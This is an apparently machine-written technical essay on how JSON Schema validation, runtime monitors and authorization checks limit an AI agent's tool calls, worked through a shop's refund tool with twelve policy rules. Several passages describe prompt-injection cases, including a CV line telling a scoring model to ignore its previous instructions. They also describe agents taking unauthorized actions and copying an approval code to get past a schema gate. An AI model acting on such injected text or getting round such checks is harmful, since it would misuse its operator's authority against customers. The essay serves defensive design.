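# Typed interfaces, schemas and authorization policy for autonomous agents

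## Tool calls, authorization and the example policy

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model produces only text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that gives outside software the name of a tool and its arguments. A call might look up an order, send an email or pay out money. Software usually checks each call against a schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts. An organization that runs an agent also has an authorization policy, a set of rules on which actions are allowed, for whom and under what conditions, such as a shop's rules on refunds. A schema can express some of these rules, and the more it expresses, the fewer other controls the agent needs.

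### How an agent acts

The major vendors use much the same loop. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the application sends the model a user's message and a list of available tools. To use a tool, the model replies with the tool's name and a JSON object of arguments (JSON is a plain-text format for structured data), then stops. The application reads the arguments, runs the operation and sends the output back along with the conversation so far. The model then makes another call or finishes with an answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a five-step flow that divides the work between model and application in the same way.

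The model never runs anything itself, so other software can always intercept a call before it takes effect. The enforcement point is the place in the software that holds a call until a check allows or denies it. This point does not always belong to the application, because Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the application normally sees those calls only after they have finished.

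Many tools come from outside the application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting them: a program that offers tools, the server, publishes a description of each one, and the application that hosts the model, the client, fetches the list and shows it to the model. Downloads of the main MCP software libraries were running at close to half a billion a month in July 2026, according to the release announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026). In each description, a field named `inputSchema` holds a JSON Schema, which is the standard language for describing which JSON documents are valid. A shop might declare a tool for looking up orders like this:

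```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Look up one order by its number",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

This schema requires an `order_id` argument, which must be text. When the model picks the tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the name `get_order` and arguments such as `{"order_id": "A-1042"}`. The server looks up the order and returns it, and the client adds it to the text that the model reads next.

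A tool call with a bad argument also returns a result. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server returns an error explaining the fault so that the model can correct the arguments and try again. This helps with accidental mistakes, but it also means that a check on tool calls has to hold against a caller that can try repeatedly and learn something from each refusal.

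### Well formed, permitted, wise

Suppose the model calls `get_order` with the number A-1042. Validation checks whether the call is well formed, which depends only on the call and the schema. The validator in *Gecko* (2026), a simulation environment for agents' tool calls, is typical. It checks that the call includes every required field and no undeclared ones, that each value has the declared type, and that numbers, strings and choices from a fixed list stay within their declared limits.

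Whether the call is permitted depends on who is asking. A-1042 is a valid order number, but it may belong to a different customer. Authorization is the decision whether a given principal (the authenticated person or service on whose authority the call is made) may perform this action on this order. Authentication only establishes who the principal is. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a specific request. They give the example of an email that is correctly addressed and formatted and passes every type check, but is still wrong because its body contains customer data from a different task.

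That survey reviews 89 sources, most of them recent, and argues that access should be decided at each tool call, because nobody granting broad access at the start of a task can anticipate what the agent will later try to do. The survey rates ten families of security mechanism against seven requirements. The requirement with the weakest coverage was limiting what an agent can piece together from several permitted reads. Only two of the ten families addressed it, and both did so only in part. Two of the authors made these ratings by judging literature that they selected, so the ratings are better evidence of what researchers have worked on than of how well any of it performs.

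The MCP specification requires a server to validate all inputs and, as a separate duty, to implement access controls. Common agent frameworks provide input validation but leave access control to the developer, as *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found in its audit of LangChain and LangGraph.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, tested schema validation on 192 cases in which an agent reads text that an attacker could have written and then proposes an action. With no check, the agent used a malicious tool or endpoint in every case. Once a schema constrained the output, this fell to zero and all the harmless actions went through. But actions whose decisive values came from the attacker's text still ran in 100% of cases, because those values had the right shape. Santos-Grueiro writes that schema validation "checks form, not authority", so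 even a strict schema did not test what made these actions unauthorized. A gate that also checked the source of each value stopped all of them. The cases were constructed, so the 100% does not measure how often attacks succeed in practice.

A tool call can be well formed and permitted and still be a poor choice. For example, a refund may satisfy all of a shop's rules when the customer had asked for a replacement. In a second experiment by Santos-Grueiro, on agents that edit code, the gate authorized the action and the action ran, but the task still failed in 35 of 400 episodes. An authorization policy limits what an agent may do, but choosing well within those limits depends on the model's competence and human review.

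### Why the model counts as an untrusted caller

A conventional program calls a payment service only where its author wrote the call. An agent's next call depends on everything the model has read, and designers distrust the outcome for two reasons.

Models make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), a paper on tool calling over long contexts, lists invented arguments and calls to nonexistent functions among the common errors. A validator catches a call to a nonexistent function, but it accepts an invented order number that is in the right format.

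The other reason is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a document or message and wrongly treats it as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may comply because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two, whereas a database can keep commands apart from data. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, found a flaw of this kind in a large European bank's assistant, where the description field of a two-cent transfer could turn the assistant into a channel for phishing. *Cybercriminals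 Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now building tools for such attacks.

Santos-Grueiro also had models choose between an authorized action and one that took a protected value directly from text an attacker could alter. Open-weight models chose the unauthorized action in 196 of 300 adversarial cases, and four commercial models from mid-2026 did so in 85 of 400. Stating the policy in the prompt cut these counts to 67 of 300 and 0 of 400. The zero is a good result for prompting, but it comes from a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker can keep rewording an attack until it works.

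Guidance for developers therefore puts the authorization decision outside the model. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, authorization that exists only in prompt instructions is insufficient, and a deterministic check outside the model must happen before the tool runs. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, applies this to ownership and says the server must use the caller's identity to check, on every call, that the caller owns the requested resource. Surapani and colleagues call models "unreliable authorization subjects", without assuming they are malicious, and treat their output as one input to the decision. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorization rules for agents, has the stricter aim of blocking a forbidden call even when the agent proposes it deliberately. The enforcement point then doesn't need to determine whether the model made a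 mistake, followed an attacker's text or meant to break the rule.

### The confused deputy

The danger in a refund agent is that it has more power than the people it talks to. Security researchers call what can go wrong the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler was in a directory named SYSX and had permission to write there because it kept a file of usage statistics in that directory. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

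Each part had worked as intended, and the file name was valid. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own license to write in SYSX, and could not express which it was using for a given write. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to misuse that authority. Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could not refuse files in other directories, since users had good reasons to name them, and a ban on the billing file would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. The conditions for opening a file grew until they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

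An agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, but Surapani and colleagues list three added difficulties: a model's choices are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, the authority behind a call may be spread over users, operators, other agents and services, and the attacker's request arrives inside an email or document where nothing marks it as a request. David C goes further and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because, in his view, it cannot be repaired as Hardy's compiler could. He recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

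The rule works very well for an assistant that summarizes strangers' emails. A refund agent cannot follow it fully, because its job is to read customers' messages and then spend the shop's money, which customers have no power to do themselves. The limits on that spending therefore have to come from something other than a lack of privilege.

### The refund tool and its twelve rules

An online shop that uses such an agent serves as the worked example. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up orders, writes replies and can pay out money through one tool:

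`issue_refund(order_id, amount, store_credit, method, destination)`

Here `amount` is the money to return, in dollars, and `store_credit` is any further sum to give as credit with the shop. The `method` is a bank transfer or a card refund, and `destination` holds the details of where the money goes, such as an account number. The shop's written policy has twelve rules:

- R1. The amount is above 0 and at most $500.
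- R2. A bank transfer needs an account number, and a card refund must not have one.
- R3. The amount plus the store credit is at most $500.
- R4. The refund is at most what the customer paid for the order.
- R5. The order belongs to the customer in this session.
- R6. The refund takes place within 30 days of delivery.
- R7. A customer gets at most $1,000 in any 24 hours.
- R8. An identity check on the customer succeeded earlier in the session.
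- R9. Someone other than the requester approves any refund above $200.
- R10. The destination is the original payment method, taken from the order record.
- R11. Customer data reaches nobody else.
- R12. Late refunds are allowed only if the fault is the shop's.

In R5 and R8, "session" means the shop's own record of one conversation with one customer, because MCP has had no session of its own since the July 2026 release, in which each request is independent. R10 restricts where the agent gets the destination as well as what the destination is. The agent may not copy an account number from a message, even one described there as the customer's usual account. R11 applies beyond `issue_refund` to every tool through which the agent can send information out, including its replies. Applying R12's exception to R6 requires a person or a system to establish whose fault a late refund was.

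A human clerk could follow this list on the first day and ask a supervisor about unusual cases. For the agent, software must be able to decide whether each rule is met before the money is sent. Which of the twelve rules can the schema of `issue_refund` enforce, which others can capabilities or programming-language types enforce, and what must enforce the rest?

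## Sorting the rules by what each one depends on

However well it is written, a check can enforce a rule only if it receives the information the rule depends on. For the $500 limit in R1, a check needs one number from the tool call, while for the ownership rule, R5, it needs the order number, the customer's identity and access to the shop's database.

### Seven classes of rule

A check is a function that takes some inputs and returns allow or deny. Write *a* for the arguments of the call, *p* for the principal, *D* for the shop's stored records and *t* for the current time. Write *h* for the history, which is the record of the agent's earlier calls and their results, and *s* for provenance, the record of which source or earlier call each value came from. Finally, *j* is a decision by a person. The classes are then:

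- One argument: *f*(*a*ᵢ)
- Several arguments of one call: *f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ)
- Records: *f*(*a*, *p*, *D*)
- Clock: *f*(*a*, *p*, *D*, *t*)
- History: *f*(*a*, *p*, *D*, *t*, *h*)
- Provenance: *f*(*a*, *p*, *D*, *t*, *h*, *s*)
- Human judgement: *f*(*a*, *p*, *D*, *t*, *h*, *s*, *j*)

A rule belongs to the first class on the list whose function can decide it.

| Rule | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
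| R1. Amount above 0 and at most $500 | One argument | Both limits are constants, so `amount` settles it. |
| R2. Account number for bank transfers only | Several arguments | What `destination` must contain depends on `method`. |
| R3. Amount plus store credit at most $500 | Several arguments | Two sums can each be under $500 and together exceed it. |
| R4. At most what the customer paid | Records | The price paid is in the order record. |
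| R5. Order belongs to this customer | Records | The check compares the order's owner with the principal. |
| R6. Within 30 days of delivery | Clock | The same call is fine on day 30 and too late on day 31. |
| R7. At most $1,000 in any 24 hours | History | The total includes the customer's earlier refunds. |
| R8. Identity check succeeded earlier | History | Only the result of an earlier call shows this. |
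| R9. Second person approves above $200 | Human judgement | Software can confirm that an approval exists but cannot supply it. |
| R10. Destination taken from the order record | Provenance | Even the right account number breaks the rule if the agent copied it from a message. |
| R11. Customer data reaches nobody else | Provenance | The check must trace which outgoing text derives from whose data. |
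| R12. Late refunds only if the shop is at fault | Human judgement | Somebody has to decide whose fault it was. |

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, sorted the requirements in three agent benchmarks by enforcement mechanism, and their airline examples fit these classes well. Checking that a user owns a ticket before an agent cancels it requires a lookup in the records. A rule that blocks every other tool until `authenticate_user` succeeds depends on history. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 74% of the requirements, mostly through simple checks like the ownership one. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also uses checks that depend on records, written as small Python functions over a tool's arguments and the state of the database.

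### How wording changes the class

R4 can move between classes with a small change to the tool. Suppose the shop adds an argument called `order_total`. R4 then becomes `amount <= order_total`, a comparison of two arguments that needs no database. But the model fills in both arguments, so if it gives a total of $900 for a $90 order, a $500 refund passes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that got past authentication checks in a similar way, by making up user identifiers. To ensure the total is correct, the check must look it up in the database.

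AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* makes a similar distinction. It recommends strict tool use, which forces the model's arguments to match the schema, but notes that this does not cover relationships between fields, constraints from external state, or values unavailable to the model.

Rewording can also make a vague rule checkable. Hong and colleagues discuss an airline rule against offering compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it. Deciding what counts as an explicit request takes common sense, so they suggest a cruder rule that blocks the compensation tools until the user's response is exactly "compensation". A program can check that, but the rule also turns away people who ask in other words. The shop could treat R12 the same way by defining fault as damage recorded by the carrier. Checking R12 would then take only a lookup, but the shop would reject some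 fair claims.

Alternatively, a clerk could decide each case and save the answer in the order record for the check to read. This works only if the agent cannot write to that field. Otherwise, R12 has the same flaw as R4 does when the model supplies the total.

Whether a rule depends on records or on history is partly determined by what the shop stores. If the identity-check tool saves its result in the session record, R8 becomes a lookup as well. The information still has to come from an earlier event, but a simpler check can then read it from the record.

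### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Even with the right inputs, a monitor cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break the policy. For an agent, the steps are tool calls. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens.

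The proof rests on three limits. The monitor observes a single run, so the policy must be one that judges each run by itself. It cannot observe the future and the run may end at any moment, so it cannot let a violation through in the hope that a later step will repair it. And if it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Any policy that fits these limits has a particular form: every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. If *P* is the set of acceptable runs and σ is a run, then

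σ ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P* for every continuation τ,

where σ[..*i*] is the run up to step *i*.

Schneider's simplest example is a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it blocks sending in the second. R8 works the same way with the states "not verified" and "verified". Schneider's monitor ends the run, whereas an enforcement point usually blocks the call and lets the agent continue. However, he showed that allowing monitors to notify the program instead of ending the run does not change which policies they can enforce.

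A monitor cannot enforce a rule that every customer who returns an item eventually gets a refund. No finite run breaks this rule, because the refund could always come next, so there is never a moment at which to step in. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken payment. A monitor can block every action except delivery, but it cannot make the seller deliver. None of the shop's twelve rules has this form, since each one forbids something.

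Some safety properties also cannot be enforced by halting the agent. A rule that no customer waits more than 48 hours for a decision forbids a bad thing, but halting the agent does not end the wait. Schneider notes that a monitor could enforce a limit counted in execution steps but not the same limit in seconds. Basin et al. (2012) refined his model to handle such cases by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can still enforce R6, because it only has to refuse late refunds.

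Schneider showed that when several monitors of this kind run side by side, they enforce all of their policies. The shop can therefore use a different mechanism for each rule, as long as every mechanism can stop the call.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to gates that approve or block an agent's tool calls. A deterministic gate can enforce a safety policy if and only if it has enough memory to tell acceptable histories from unacceptable ones, given reliable answers to any outside questions it depends on. Ray's example is a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and gets the day from a trusted clock. R7 needs more memory because its limit applies to any 24-hour period. With only a daily total, a customer could collect $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after, so the gate must record the time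 of each refund.

The condition about reliable answers excludes many rules, such as one Ray also considers, against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. The gate can look up the recipient, but only a fallible judge can decide whether a text contains personal data, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that judge.

### Holding actions back and adding them

A monitor with more powers can enforce more policies. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied edit automata, monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert their own.

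Suppose the shop requires an entry in the audit log after every refund, and the agent calls `issue_refund` first and `log_refund` second. If a monitor that can only allow an action or stop the run allows the refund, the agent may never write the entry. If it stops the run, it blocks an agent that was about to comply. An edit automaton can hold back the refund while reporting to the agent that it went through. When the agent calls `log_refund`, the automaton releases both actions. If the agent never makes that call, the refund is not issued.

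Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique covers every reasonable policy in a class they call infinite renewal properties. In such a policy, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable state, meaning that infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. The class contains all safety properties and also transactions, which may pass through unacceptable states before they finish. ("Reasonable" means that a program can decide whether a finite run is acceptable and that doing nothing is acceptable.)

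The technique fails when the agent needs a real result from the outside world. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply and then undo the sending. If the audit entry must include the bank's receipt number, the refund has to happen before the agent can write the entry. Ray proves that his gates are strictly weaker than edit automata, because they decide before an irreversible action and cannot buffer it. His example of the difference is a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation.

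### Rules that compare several runs

R11 is the only one of the twelve rules that neither kind of monitor can enforce exactly. Suppose customers A and B share an address, and the agent reads both files before it answers A. If B's file contains a fraud note, the agent offers A only a card refund. If it doesn't, the agent also offers store credit. Both replies are ordinary messages that don't mention B, but the reply A gets depends on B's file, so information about B has reached A. Detecting this requires comparing two runs that differ only in B's file.

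*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of such policies. An ordinary property classifies individual runs as acceptable or unacceptable, while a hyperproperty classifies whole sets of runs. A limit on average response time across all runs is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others. The paper also describes a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A second system always outputs the secret bit, which violates that policy. But every run of the second system is also a possible run of the first, so no single run can show that the policy was violated.

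Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for agents in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10; in the other it is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Each run obeys the rule on its own, so flagging either one is a false alarm. A monitor of single runs that never raises a false alarm therefore detects none of these violations, whatever model or algorithm it uses.

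They then gave such pairs to nine language models acting as judges, with 30 trials per model. When judging one action at a time, eight models never blocked anything, and the ninth did so in 3 trials, compared with 1 in a harmless control. All nine blocked an obvious violation every time, so general leniency doesn't explain the result. When shown both runs together, eight models flagged the problem in all 30 trials and the other flagged it in 17. The pairs came from a solver built to find them, and a real agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not leak in any of 80 scheduling trials. The experiment therefore measures what monitors miss but not how often agents misbehave in this way.

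In practice, designers enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check from one run. Taint tracking labels data from a protected source, follows the label through each step and blocks labeled values from leaving. It would stop the agent from pasting B's address into a message to A, but it would also block some harmless messages. It would miss the store-credit case, because no part of B's file appears in the reply. The shop could cover that case by forbidding every message to A once the agent has read B's file, but this would also block replies that the file did not influence. Pandey and colleagues point out that generating each message from permitted data alone prevents the leak without the need to detect it. In the shop, the program that writes to A would never receive B's file.

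### Two histories that end in the same call

The inputs to a check also set a simpler limit, which applies to R8 and most of the other rules. Consider two sessions:

```
Session 1:  verify_identity() -> succeeded
            get_order("A-1042")
            issue_refund("A-1042", 120, ...)

Session 2:  get_order("A-1042")
            issue_refund("A-1042", 120, ...)
```

R8 allows the refund in session 1 and forbids it in session 2, but the two refund calls are identical. A checker that is a function of the call alone must return the same result both times. It either allows both refunds and misses the violation in session 2, or refuses both and blocks an honest customer in session 1. A more capable checker does no better, because the difference between the sessions is not in its input.

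The argument works for any missing input, because the call can stay the same while that input changes. The input is the order's owner in the database for R5, the date for R6, and where the agent found the account number for R10.

It also applies to a checker with a partial memory. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, classified policies by the information a monitor must keep, from nothing to the full history. One of his intermediate monitors records which events have occurred but not their order. That is enough to enforce the Chinese Wall policy, under which a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open a competitor's, but not a policy that allows only the sequences *abcd* and *badc*. The monitor's record is the same after *a* and *b* in either order, so if it accepts *badc* it must also accept *abdc*. R9 raises the same difficulty if the agent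 can edit a refund request, because a monitor that ignores order cannot distinguish a request that someone approved after the last edit from one that the agent changed after approval.

Pandey and colleagues showed the effect of the missing input by running an agent on a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. Every call was within the agent's permissions, yet the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task still allowed violations in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures allowed none and blocked no harmless runs.

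A checker can have the input it needs and still use it badly. Ray took the final calls from 123 task plans and made two versions of each, identical except that the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other. A judge given only the action must score 50% at picking the unauthorized version. With the source included, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 96.7%, but one with 3 billion scored only 56.1%. An ordinary program that reads a reliable source label would not have this problem.

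A designer can also put the missing information into the call. Fong observes that if every event carries its position in the sequence, a monitor that remembers only a set of events can enforce any policy that a monitor with the full history could. The shop could have its identity check return a signed token and make `issue_refund` require that token as an argument, so the refund call would contain evidence of the earlier check. The check on the refund call would still have to verify the signature, since the model could make up a token.

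A schema validator can use only the call and the schema, so of the twelve rules as written, it could fully enforce only R1, R2 and R3. Whether it does depends on what the schema language can express.

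## Writing rules into a JSON Schema

A JSON Schema is itself a JSON document. It consists of keywords, each of which accepts or rejects some part of the input, and a validator accepts a call only if every keyword does. The shop could publish this schema for `issue_refund`:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 500 },
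    "store_credit": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 500 },
    "method": { "enum": ["bank_transfer", "card_refund"] },
    "destination": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "account_number": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8,12}$" }
      },
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "store_credit", "method", "destination"],
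  "additionalProperties": false,
  "if": { "properties": { "method": { "const": "bank_transfer" } } },
  "then": { "properties": { "destination": { "required": ["account_number"] } } },
  "else": { "properties": { "destination": { "not": { "required": ["account_number"] } } } }
}
```

The entry for `amount` enforces R1. `exclusiveMinimum` rejects zero, and `maximum` allows 500 but nothing higher. `"type": "number"` is equally necessary because the two limits apply only to numbers. Without it, a validator would accept the text `"9000"`, and a tool that converts text to numbers would pay out $9,000.

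The last three lines enforce R2. `if` tests whether the method is a bank transfer. If it is, `then` requires an account number. Otherwise, `else` rejects any destination that has one. The `pattern` is also needed because `required` checks only that a field is present and would accept an empty account number.

Conditions like this are new to MCP tools. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) explains that MCP did not allow that version's full vocabulary until the July 2026 release. Before then, developers often wrote such rules into the tool's description, where the model might not follow them.

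`"additionalProperties": false` forbids fields that the schema does not declare. The shop needs it both at the top level and inside `destination`. At the top level, it stops the model from adding a field such as `"override_limit": true`, which would matter if the tool's code read it. Inside `destination`, it helps enforce R2, since a card refund could otherwise include a bank account under another name, such as `iban`.

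### Two calls through the validator

Suppose the agent proposes this refund:

```json
{
  "order_id": "A-1042",
  "amount": 120,
  "store_credit": 0,
  "method": "bank_transfer",
  "destination": { "account_number": "40817265" }
}
```

The validator finds all five required arguments and no others. Both sums are numbers within their limits, and the method is on the list. The `if` test succeeds, so the validator applies `then`, finds an account number and accepts the call.

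If the method changes to `card_refund` and the other arguments stay the same, each argument is still acceptable by itself. But the `if` test now fails, so the validator applies `else`. The destination contains an account number, which `else` forbids, so the validator rejects the call. The agent can correct the call by sending an empty destination.

### A limit on a sum

R3 caps the amount and the store credit together at $500. If the agent proposes an amount of 400 and a store credit of 300, each is under 500, so the validator accepts the call and the customer gets $700. Enforcing R3 requires a check like `amount + store_credit <= 500`, but no standard keyword adds two fields or uses one as a limit on the other. The closest is `uniqueItems`, which only compares items within a single array for equality.

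If the shop deals in whole dollars, the schema can list the permitted combinations instead, with one branch for each amount:

```
"anyOf": [
  { "properties": { "amount": { "const": 0 }, "store_credit": { "maximum": 500 } } },
  { "properties": { "amount": { "const": 1 }, "store_credit": { "maximum": 499 } } },
  { "properties": { "amount": { "const": 2 }, "store_credit": { "maximum": 498 } } },
  ...
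]
```

This takes 501 branches, although R1 makes the one for zero unnecessary. Together they cover 501 + 500 + … + 1 = 125,751 pairs of sums. Using cents would take 50,001 branches.

No list of this kind can be shorter. A branch restricts each field separately, so if it accepts two calls, it must also accept a call that takes its amount from one and its store credit from the other. There are 501 pairs that add up to exactly 500, and each needs its own branch. For example, a branch that accepted both (100, 400) and (200, 300) would also accept (200, 400), which comes to $600. A nested schema could be much smaller if the tool took each number as a list of digits, because the schema could then spell out the rules for adding columns and carrying. However, few people would be able to review it.

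The shop has simpler options, but they have drawbacks. It could cap each sum at $250, which would guarantee R3 but also block an ordinary $400 refund. It could move store credit into a separate tool, but then the total would depend on an earlier call, and R3 would become a rule about call history. A policy engine can express R3 in one line.

### Why the language cannot add

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is now standardizing JSON Schema. Its working group started in April 2026 and aims to request publication by the end of May 2027 (IETF, *JSON Schema (jsonschema)*, 2026). The group's August 2026 draft, *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), explains the design behind the failure on R3.

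According to the draft, "most keywords are context-free", meaning that each checks its own part of the document without referring to the rest. The validator also evaluates each schema object independently, so it does not have to carry information between parts of the document. This keeps validation fast and simple, but a check on `store_credit` cannot use the value of `amount`.

JSON Schema can express R2, even though the rule involves two fields, because each test compares a single field with something fixed in the schema. One test checks whether `method` is `bank_transfer`, the other looks for an account number in `destination`, and the validator combines the two yes-or-no answers. It cannot express R3, because the limit on one field is a number that the validator would have to compute from the other. Similarly, the draft's example schema for a meeting invitation requires a start time whenever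 there is an end time, but cannot require the meeting to end after it starts.

The draft also requires that a validation keyword depend only on the schema and the input, so validation keywords cannot express R4 or any of the later rules. Dusseault and colleagues allow for separate software that queries outside data, but they place it outside the standard's scope.

The draft is still a work in progress and warns developers not to adopt it yet in place of the widely used versions. *JSON Structure* (Vasters, 2026) proposes a rival language with the same limit. Under its validation rules, validators also process each keyword independently, and no keyword adds or compares two fields.

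### Borrowing a value from another field

Developers have asked for a way around this, including a proposed keyword called `$data`. json-everything's *A Vocabulary for Accessing Data Stored in JSON (2023)* (2023) defines an extension that covers the same uses. With it, the shop could limit the store credit to the amount refunded:

```json
"store_credit": {
  "type": "number",
  "data": { "maximum": "/amount" }
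}
```

The validator looks up `/amount` in the call. If the value is 120, it builds the ordinary rule `"maximum": 120` and applies that to the store credit. This lets a schema compare two arguments, but the extension can only fetch a value, not calculate one, and R3 needs a maximum of 500 minus the amount. The shop could add an argument called `credit_limit` and have the model do the subtraction, but nothing would check the result.

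The extension can also refer to external documents, but this doesn't let the validator look up the price needed for R4, the limit set by what the customer paid. The reference is a fixed address in the schema, and the validator cannot build it from the order number in the call. The shop's own software would first have to look up the price and put it in a document for each session.

Security also depends on what happens when a lookup fails. If a reference under `data` cannot be resolved, validation stops with an error. Under a second keyword, `optionalData`, the validator drops the affected rule and continues, so a caller can escape the limit by leaving out the field that sets it. A validator that lacks the extension is a further risk. In the working group's May 2026 draft, Dusseault and colleagues recommend treating unsupported keywords as annotations, which do not affect the result. A validator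 that did this would accept any store credit without warning.

The IETF working group's charter, *JSON Schema (jsonschema)*, limits the standard to features in known use. Supporters of a keyword like `data` would therefore have to show that people already rely on it.

### How long validation can take

Validating data against a JSON Schema can take a long time, even though the language cannot add two numbers. *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* (Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues, 2023) shows that for versions before 2019, the time needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the schema and the input. For version 2020-12, it proves that validation is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

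The cause is a feature called dynamic references. An ordinary reference always points to the same part of a schema, but where a dynamic reference points can depend on how the validator reached the reference. Developers can replace dynamic references with ordinary ones, but the schema may grow exponentially.

The refund schema has no dynamic references. Attouche and colleagues showed that even with them, validation time for any fixed schema grows only polynomially with the size of the input. A shop that writes its own schemas therefore runs little risk that a long or strange tool call will make validation too slow. The risk is greater for software that loads schemas from strangers, as an MCP client may do when it connects to an unfamiliar server. Attouche and colleagues also found that many established validators take exponential time on some schemas that a better algorithm could handle quickly.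 Caldeira advises implementers to limit the depth of schemas and the time spent on validation, and not to fetch external references automatically.

### Strings that contain another language

Suppose the shop adds a tool named `search_orders` with one argument, `query`, which holds an SQL database query. The argument's type is `string`, so the validator accepts the SQL whether it reads one order, reads every customer's address or deletes the whole table.

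A pattern helps less than it seems to. JSON Schema patterns may match anywhere in the text unless the author anchors them, so the pattern `SELECT` accepts this:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders; -- SELECT
```

The anchored pattern `^SELECT` rejects that command but accepts `SELECT * FROM customers`. It also accepts `SELECT 1; DELETE FROM orders`, which some databases will run as two commands. The author could keep adding exceptions, but a query's effect depends on how the database parses it and on what the tables contain, and the validator has no access to either.

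Shell commands raise the same problem, since one line can chain several programs together. For web addresses, JSON Schema has a `format` keyword, but Dusseault and colleagues define it mainly as an annotation, so a validator may not check it. A validator that does check it confirms only that the address is well formed, not that the agent may send data there. The draft's keywords for documents embedded in strings are also annotations.

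The usual remedy is a narrower tool. `get_order` takes only an order number, and the tool's own code builds the query around it. The schema can then check the form of the order number, but the agent can no longer run queries that the developer did not foresee. Some arguments, such as a reply to a customer, have to stay free text, so a schema cannot enforce R11, the rule against disclosing customer data.

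### An approval code in the schema

R9 requires someone other than the requester to approve any refund above $200. A schema can appear to enforce such a rule, as in a demonstration by Caldeira of a bank's `transfer_funds` tool. For transfers above $10,000, the schema requires a field named `compliance_approval_code` and fixes its value with `const`:

```json
"compliance_approval_code": { "const": "CMP-DEMO-2026" }
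```

Caldeira sent a transfer of $12,500 without the code to two versions of the tool. One had the rule only in its description and returned "transfer rejected", which did not show the agent what to fix. The other validated the call against the schema and named the missing field. The agent then copied the code from the user's prompt and tried again, and the transfer went through.

The schema made the agent more reliable, but the code does not prove that anyone approved the transfer. Any model that can read the schema can copy the code, and an attacker whose text reaches the model can tell it to. Caldeira calls the code a non-secret placeholder and writes that a real system would verify the authorization on the server and keep the value out of the schema.

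Hiding the value doesn't solve the problem. A schema that checks a code with `const` has to contain that code. The shop could keep a second, private schema on its server, but the code would be a shared password. The agent could reuse it once it had appeared in a conversation, and the code wouldn't show which refund a supervisor had approved or for how much. Evidence of approval has to be tied to one particular refund, and verifying it takes a lookup or a signature check, neither of which JSON Schema provides.

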